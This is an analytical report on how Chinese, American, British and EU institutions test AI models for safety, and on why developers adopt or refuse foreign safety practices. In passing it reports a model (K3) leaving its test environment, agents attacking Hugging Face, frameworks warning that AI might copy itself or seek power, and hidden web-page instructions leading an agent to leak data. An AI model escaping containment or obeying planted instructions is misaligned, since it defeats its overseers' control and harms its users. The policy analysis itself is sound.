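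CAISI has nevertheless published results that don't suit Lutnick's argument. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, so it couldn't pick the least flattering ones afterwards, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

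Other testers have interests of their own. The Shanghai laboratory trains models. CAICT has reason to keep companies' names out of its results, because its parent ministry is responsible for helping the Chinese industry grow and because companies volunteer for its assessments and could stop if it embarrassed them. Britain's AISI has no national champion as large as OpenAI or Alibaba to protect, but it works closely with CAISI and depends on American companies for early access to their models.

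Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, takes AISI's study of open-weight models as a sign that the gap between "the controllable frontier" and freely available models is shrinking. AISI itself warned that today's best hacking abilities might soon be available "without the same safeguards". Clark has an interest in the subject because he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with the companies that give theirs away. AISI's measurements support his claim that the gap is shrinking, but his description of the open models as "lawless" is his own judgement.

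Findings are more convincing when testers with opposing interests agree on them, or when they count against the tester's own side. By that standard, the best-supported claim about safeguards is that the Claude and GPT families resisted misuse better than most of their competitors in 2025. CAISI found that American models did much better than DeepSeek, and Concordia, which is partly based in Beijing and had no obvious reason to favor American companies, ranked Claude and GPT highest. CAICT's finding that the safeguards of some Chinese models failed under attack is consistent with both results. The evaluation of K2.5 suggests that at least one important Chinese model still refused too few harmful requests in early 2026.

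The tests give less support to a claim about Chinese or non-Western models as a group. MiniMax did nearly as well as Claude in the terrorism pilot, and Falcon3 did about as well. Concordia found that only two model families scored consistently well, so those of other Western developers, such as Google, did not. The tests also do not establish that American models are less prone to loss of control, since Concordia found weak honesty scores and little progress across the field.

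The testers also differ somewhat on capability. AISI put V4 Pro five to seven months behind the closed models on hacking, while CAISI put it eight months behind across all subjects. They used different tasks and comparison models, so the difference need not reflect national bias. A shared test of the same model, run the same way, could resolve the difference, but China is outside the network of safety institutes that runs such exercises.

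A Chinese proposal might eventually help countries use one another's safety test results. In March 2026 China's main AI standards committee set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's results. To rely on a Chinese result, American or British officials would need to know at least which model was tested, and CAICT usually omits this information.

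## Why developers adopt or refuse safety practices from abroad

Naver and G42 have published safety frameworks, while the leading Chinese companies apparently have not. The fifth premise, that non-Western suppliers may not keep Western laboratories' safety practices, therefore already holds for some suppliers. Whether it continues to hold depends on why developers adopt or refuse those practices, and the six usual explanations predict different behaviour.

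| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Legal duty at home | Developers run the tests their government requires and few others |
| Foreign customers and cloud platforms | Exporters do what buyers and regulators abroad insist on, or leave the market |
| Reputation among researchers | Disclosures appear in journals and joint statements, where peers will see them |
| The developer's own view of the risk | Developers take precautions nobody required, starting with the dangers they think are near |
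| Too few staff and computers | Richer companies test more, and cheap practices spread anyway |
| Suspicion of American motives | People refuse a practice from an American competitor and accept it from a neutral body |

Most companies probably have several reasons for adopting safety practices, but the dates of adoption help to separate them. Naver published its safety framework in June 2024, a month after signing the Seoul commitments and nineteen months before South Korea's AI law took effect, so legal duty can't explain the decision. Reputation might, since the South Korean government had co-hosted the summit. G42 published its framework in February 2025, in a country without a comprehensive AI law. Ten months earlier it had accepted binding assurances on security and responsible use as part of Microsoft's investment, and it still wanted American chips. The Technology Innovation Institute,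 also in Abu Dhabi, is not on METR's list of companies with frameworks, so G42's business position probably mattered more than its nationality.

### What Chinese law requires before release

China has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Companies follow separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.

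The assessment required before a public chatbot's launch mostly concerns what the model says. Under a 2024 technical document that later became a national standard, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a smaller set of questions that ask for forbidden content. It may refuse no more than 5% of another smaller set on legitimate subjects, such as Chinese history and culture, so developers can't pass by making it refuse everything sensitive.

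Testers in the Chinese assessment don't ask a model to try to take over a company network, so a model able to do this could pass without anyone discovering it. A model could also fail for talking freely about Tiananmen, even if it were poor at hacking. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services for the public in China, so a laboratory that only published weights, or sold access only abroad, would fall outside them.

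China enforces its rules on AI-generated content. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that in April the cyberspace regulator had local authorities sanction three popular apps, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI-generated material properly. The maximum fine for serious violations of the Cybersecurity Law rose in January to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million. But no binding Chinese rule appears to require companies to test whether their models could help with a biological weapon.

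### The national framework and its drafters

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers more than content. It comes from TC260, the country's main AI safety standards committee, which works under the cyberspace regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) compares the 2024 first edition to a declaration of goals and principles.

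Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. It warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. It also warned that a flaw in an open base model can pass to everything built on it, and that criminals can retrain published weights for their own purposes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the new version as a significant evolution that kept the Communist Party's focus on "information content risks". China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called it a "major leap" from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. But version 2.0 was guidance, and it set no level of ability above which developers had to keep weights private.

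TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which replaced the previous version on 14 September 2026, warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and might develop at a speed and in a direction that people cannot foresee or control. It also calls innovation the first priority. *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (Chen, 2026) reports that Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said on state television that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it to assess companies. A cautious company might therefore read it as a forecast of future law.

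TC260's working group on AI safety is meant to turn such guidance into standards. Its vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, the think tank CAICT, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. AI Safety in China lists the committee's drafting priorities for the year:

- grading AI applications by security risk;
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is;
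- human-like companion services;
- agent safety;
- guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

Of the six titles, those on agents and guardrails come closest to the subjects of Western safety frameworks, but none mentions biological weapons or a threshold for stopping a release. The agent work may have the most force because China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. A policy issued in May already directs developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

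### Safety as compliance

If legal duty explains most of what Chinese companies do, we would expect them to test content thoroughly and severe risks patchily. Published tests fit that prediction, as do interviews from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

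Graylin does not name the people he spoke to or say how many there were, and people at a trade conference are not a representative sample. Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He saw a network of institutes dividing up the work, with Shanghai building tests and Beijing deciding which risks to test for. But he found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release. His account of the institutes is compatible with Graylin's account of the companies.

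China's October 2026 draft on technology exports would ban companies from sending abroad AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying itself, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Ding and Anderson report that in November Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that wants foreign users has a reason to keep its model outside the proposed ban.

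The draft can't be the whole explanation. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the ministries announced anything. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which might have worried developers regardless of the law.

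Legal duties in China may soon widen. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said it was speeding up legislation covering AI from development to use. Developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* adds that companies would get transition periods and room for trial and error. If Chinese developers adopt safety practices mainly to comply with the law, a rule requiring severe-risk tests would change what they do faster than foreign examples would.

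### European law and foreign customers

The European Union already has such a rule in its AI Act, which formally covers Chinese companies. The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges. Publishing weights that Europeans can download generally counts as placing a model on the market. Developers of free, open models are excused from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

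Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 fell below that threshold and that the largest Chinese training runs were about twice as large. The developer of a model above the threshold has to evaluate it, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply and names the risks as loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but no Chinese company. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must show another way of meeting them.

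Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but collecting the money from a company with no European office would be difficult. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, but it cannot erase the copies people have downloaded. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. A year later DeepSeek settled a different Italian case by promising clearer warnings that its chatbot could be wrong. The company evidently considered some European rules worth obeying, though adding a warning costs far less than testing models for weapons risks.

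A developer can also respond to strict rules by keeping its model out of the market. Tencent's licence for its HunyuanVideo model excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. Meta, an American company, withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in the same way. Strict rules in one market may therefore make a supplier withdraw without making its model any safer elsewhere.

Access to foreign business seems to spread safety practices only when someone who can withhold something of value requires them. According to Graylin and colleagues, text models earn little inside China, so demand from abroad has become the Chinese laboratories' main source of growth. That should put strong commercial pressure on them, but Cursor and DoorDash adopted Kimi models although Moonshot had published no safety framework, which suggests that many customers don't ask for one. G42's suppliers did set conditions. Z.ai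 sells through Amazon's cloud service, The Straits Times reports, and a cloud platform could set conditions more easily than a regulator in Brussels.

### Peer review and signatures

Researchers want their peers' respect, and Chinese laboratories recruit researchers who publish internationally. When DeepSeek submitted its paper on R1 to *Nature*, the team added details about the model's data and safety in response to reviewers' comments. This is one of the clearest cases of outsiders getting a Chinese developer to disclose more, but it happened after DeepSeek had already released the model's weights.

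Signatures on safety statements are weaker evidence that developers have adopted a practice. In July 2025 leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which asked developers for safety assurances and called for red lines that others could verify. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun, among the signatories. SemiAnalysis later reviewed StepFun and other companies and found no full set of published severe-risk tests from any of them. Zhu may have been sincere, but signing did not commit his company to anything.

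### What testing costs

Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power test less thoroughly. Some testing for severe risks is expensive, since a developer may have to retrain a copy of the model to remove its refusals, pay biologists to grade its answers, and repeat this for every major release. Moonshot was plainly short of computing power after K3's launch.

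Many useful tests cost much less. By AISI's estimates, ten attempts on its simulated company network would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although staff have to build the network and study the results. Writing a framework and publishing existing results require almost no computing, though a framework takes some staff time. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can afford all of these, yet they had not published a complete set of tests either. Scarcity might explain why Chinese tests are less elaborate, but it does little to explain the missing frameworks. The laboratories also want the chip controls lifted, which gives them a reason to blame the controls.

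Shortages of staff and money may matter more among outside evaluators. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that the China AI Safety and Development Association had no dedicated staff or budget of its own.

### How near the danger seems

Developers may take some precautions simply because they believe the risks are real. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent had cut Hy4's cyber functions that same month. His remark is consistent with Tencent taking precautions first against the danger it thinks is closest, though it doesn't prove that the company acted out of concern.

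CAICT reasoned similarly in a November 2025 report, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, that ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm would be very great but seemed unlikely soon. CAICT was more worried about hacking. In its tests of coding models, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. On this view, Chinese and American institutions may differ mainly about how likely the harms are. By CAICT's method, loss of control should have moved up the list after agents attacked Hugging Face and K3 left its test environment in the summer of 2026.

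Other Chinese researchers have worried about loss of control for longer, and their arguments don't depend on American ones. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's top leaders on AI, argued in 2025 that systems that run their own training could develop in ways people couldn't predict or control. He added that companies and countries rushing to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight. In July 2026 Concordia AI, which was monitoring 47 frontier models, said that people have less time to check each step when AI shortens a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and analysis from years to days, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). The article also reports a warning from Jin Yaochu of Westlake University that several agents working together might behave in ways nobody could predict from testing each one alone.

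Some of these researchers have influence abroad. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University helped start a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists in 2023. At the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants warned that groups with little technical skill might gain some of a state's hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

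Chinese lawyers have turned such worries into proposals. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the central government to have the power to suspend AI development in extreme cases, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University, want a permanent centre to assess how capable open models are and how widely they could spread. They think open models do not need urgent regulation yet, but could if capabilities jumped. None of these proposals is law, and the researchers who warn of extreme risks do not run DeepSeek or Alibaba.

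### Beijing's answers to Amodei

Suspicion of American motives was most obvious after Dario Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September 2026. In the essay, he also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China. The next day, Global Times dismissed the essay as a veiled call to contain China. On 14 September, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). An opinion article in China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit".

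Guo sounded less angry on Tuesday. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he said AI's speed made it more important to strengthen safeguards and keep the technology from "getting out of control", and that no country or company could solve the problem alone. China had published version 3.0 of its framework, which warns about self-improving AI, on the day of his angrier statement.

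Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argued on the Trivium China Podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem. That explanation would fit both statements. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computers. Version 3.0 of the framework lists supply cuts caused by some countries' export controls among AI's inherent risks, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026).

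Chinese experts repeated the argument in Hong Kong after Amodei's second essay. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, said "Development is paramount", but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI strategy institute, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. But he also wanted companies to be required to report incidents, a stricter rule than current federal law in the United States.

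If suspicion is the obstacle, Chinese experts should accept a practice more readily from a neutral body, and there is some evidence that they would. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of nuclear inspectors. Chinese officials have also borrowed the American compute threshold for their own export controls, so they don't reject an idea just because it is foreign. But Schaefer's reading mainly concerns the government. It can't explain why companies that copied OpenAI's request format and American training methods left out safety frameworks, which posed no threat to national pride. Her reading would gain support if Beijing required its own companies to test for the dangers it describes, and the mandatory standard on agents will be an early indication of whether it will.

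### The gene-edited twins

China has previously adopted an international scientific norm after a scandal. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A 2015 summit co-organised by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had agreed that using the technique this way would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad support in society. Chinese guidance from 2003 already forbade pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, but it carried no criminal penalty.

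More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly condemned He's work. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, the nearest existing offence. China then adopted a new Civil Code that required research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics. In March 2021, a little over two years after the scientists condemned He's work, the norm became criminal law, and implanting a gene-edited embryo now carries a sentence of up to seven years in prison.

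Several conditions made this easier. Chinese scientists had helped write the norm, so the government could enforce it without seeming to give in to foreigners. A breach was easy to define, because a doctor either implants an edited embryo or does not. Obeying did China almost no economic harm, since no large company sold embryo editing and no ministry was counting on it for growth. Hospitals and fertility clinics already needed licences, which gave officials somewhere to check. The United States was also not trying to stay ahead of China in embryo editing.

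AI shares some of these conditions. Chinese scientists have helped write international statements on AI risk, and the Chinese government has at least as much power over AI companies as over clinics. The other conditions are missing. Experts don't agree on which test result makes a model too dangerous to release. If companies obeyed a strict limit, they could lose customers, and the government could lose a technology it considers strategic. American officials also openly want a lead in AI.

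Everyone might recognise a serious accident as a breach of safety norms. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open weights. But judging by its handling of COVID-19, she also expects that Beijing would withhold details of what had happened. Foreigners might then see stricter Chinese rules without learning enough to prevent a similar accident. A company whose agent had escaped would also have strong reasons to keep quiet.

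The precedent is more encouraging for narrow prohibitions than for a general limit on capability. A ban on helping terrorists make a virus is clearly defined, has few commercial opponents and does not obviously benefit American companies. Graylin similarly expects joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse to do better in China than proposals about loss of control.

### Copying, converging and borrowing words

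A Chinese safety document may resemble a Western one because the developer adopted the same practice, copied only the wording, or solved the same problem independently. Copying usually leaves evidence. The 2024 Chinese commitments repeat phrases from the Seoul commitments, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory used British testing software. The use of the software is better evidence of adoption than the repeated phrases, because the laboratory ran the tests.

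Chinese work on agents looks more independent. OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI agent operate a person's computer, spread rapidly in China early in 2026. In March the national cyber emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make it leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, and TC260 drafted a guide covering the program from installation to removal. Chinese officials were responding to a problem on Chinese computers and would have had reason to act even if no Western laboratory had written a safety framework.

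The July 2025 revision of the Chinese companies' commitments is closer to borrowed wording. Signatories promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the text left those risks undefined and dropped the earlier version's references to agents and robots. The promise is so vague that it is hard to imagine a release that would clearly break it. CAICT also published 43 examples of how companies were keeping their promises, which Concordia AI found fairly generic and not very informative about any particular company.

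How a developer came to adopt a practice affects whether it lasts. A developer that copied Anthropic's framework may also copy its retreat from the pledge to pause. A practice that grew out of a local problem should survive policy changes at San Francisco companies, provided the problem remains. Borrowed wording can last indefinitely because it never forces the developer to make a choice. The best evidence of which kind of adoption has taken place is a decision against the company's commercial interests, such as delaying a launch or withholding a model. By that standard, Tencent's and Moonshot's cuts to their models' hacking abilities are stronger evidence than a signed commitment, but outsiders would still have to test the models to learn how much ability the companies removed.
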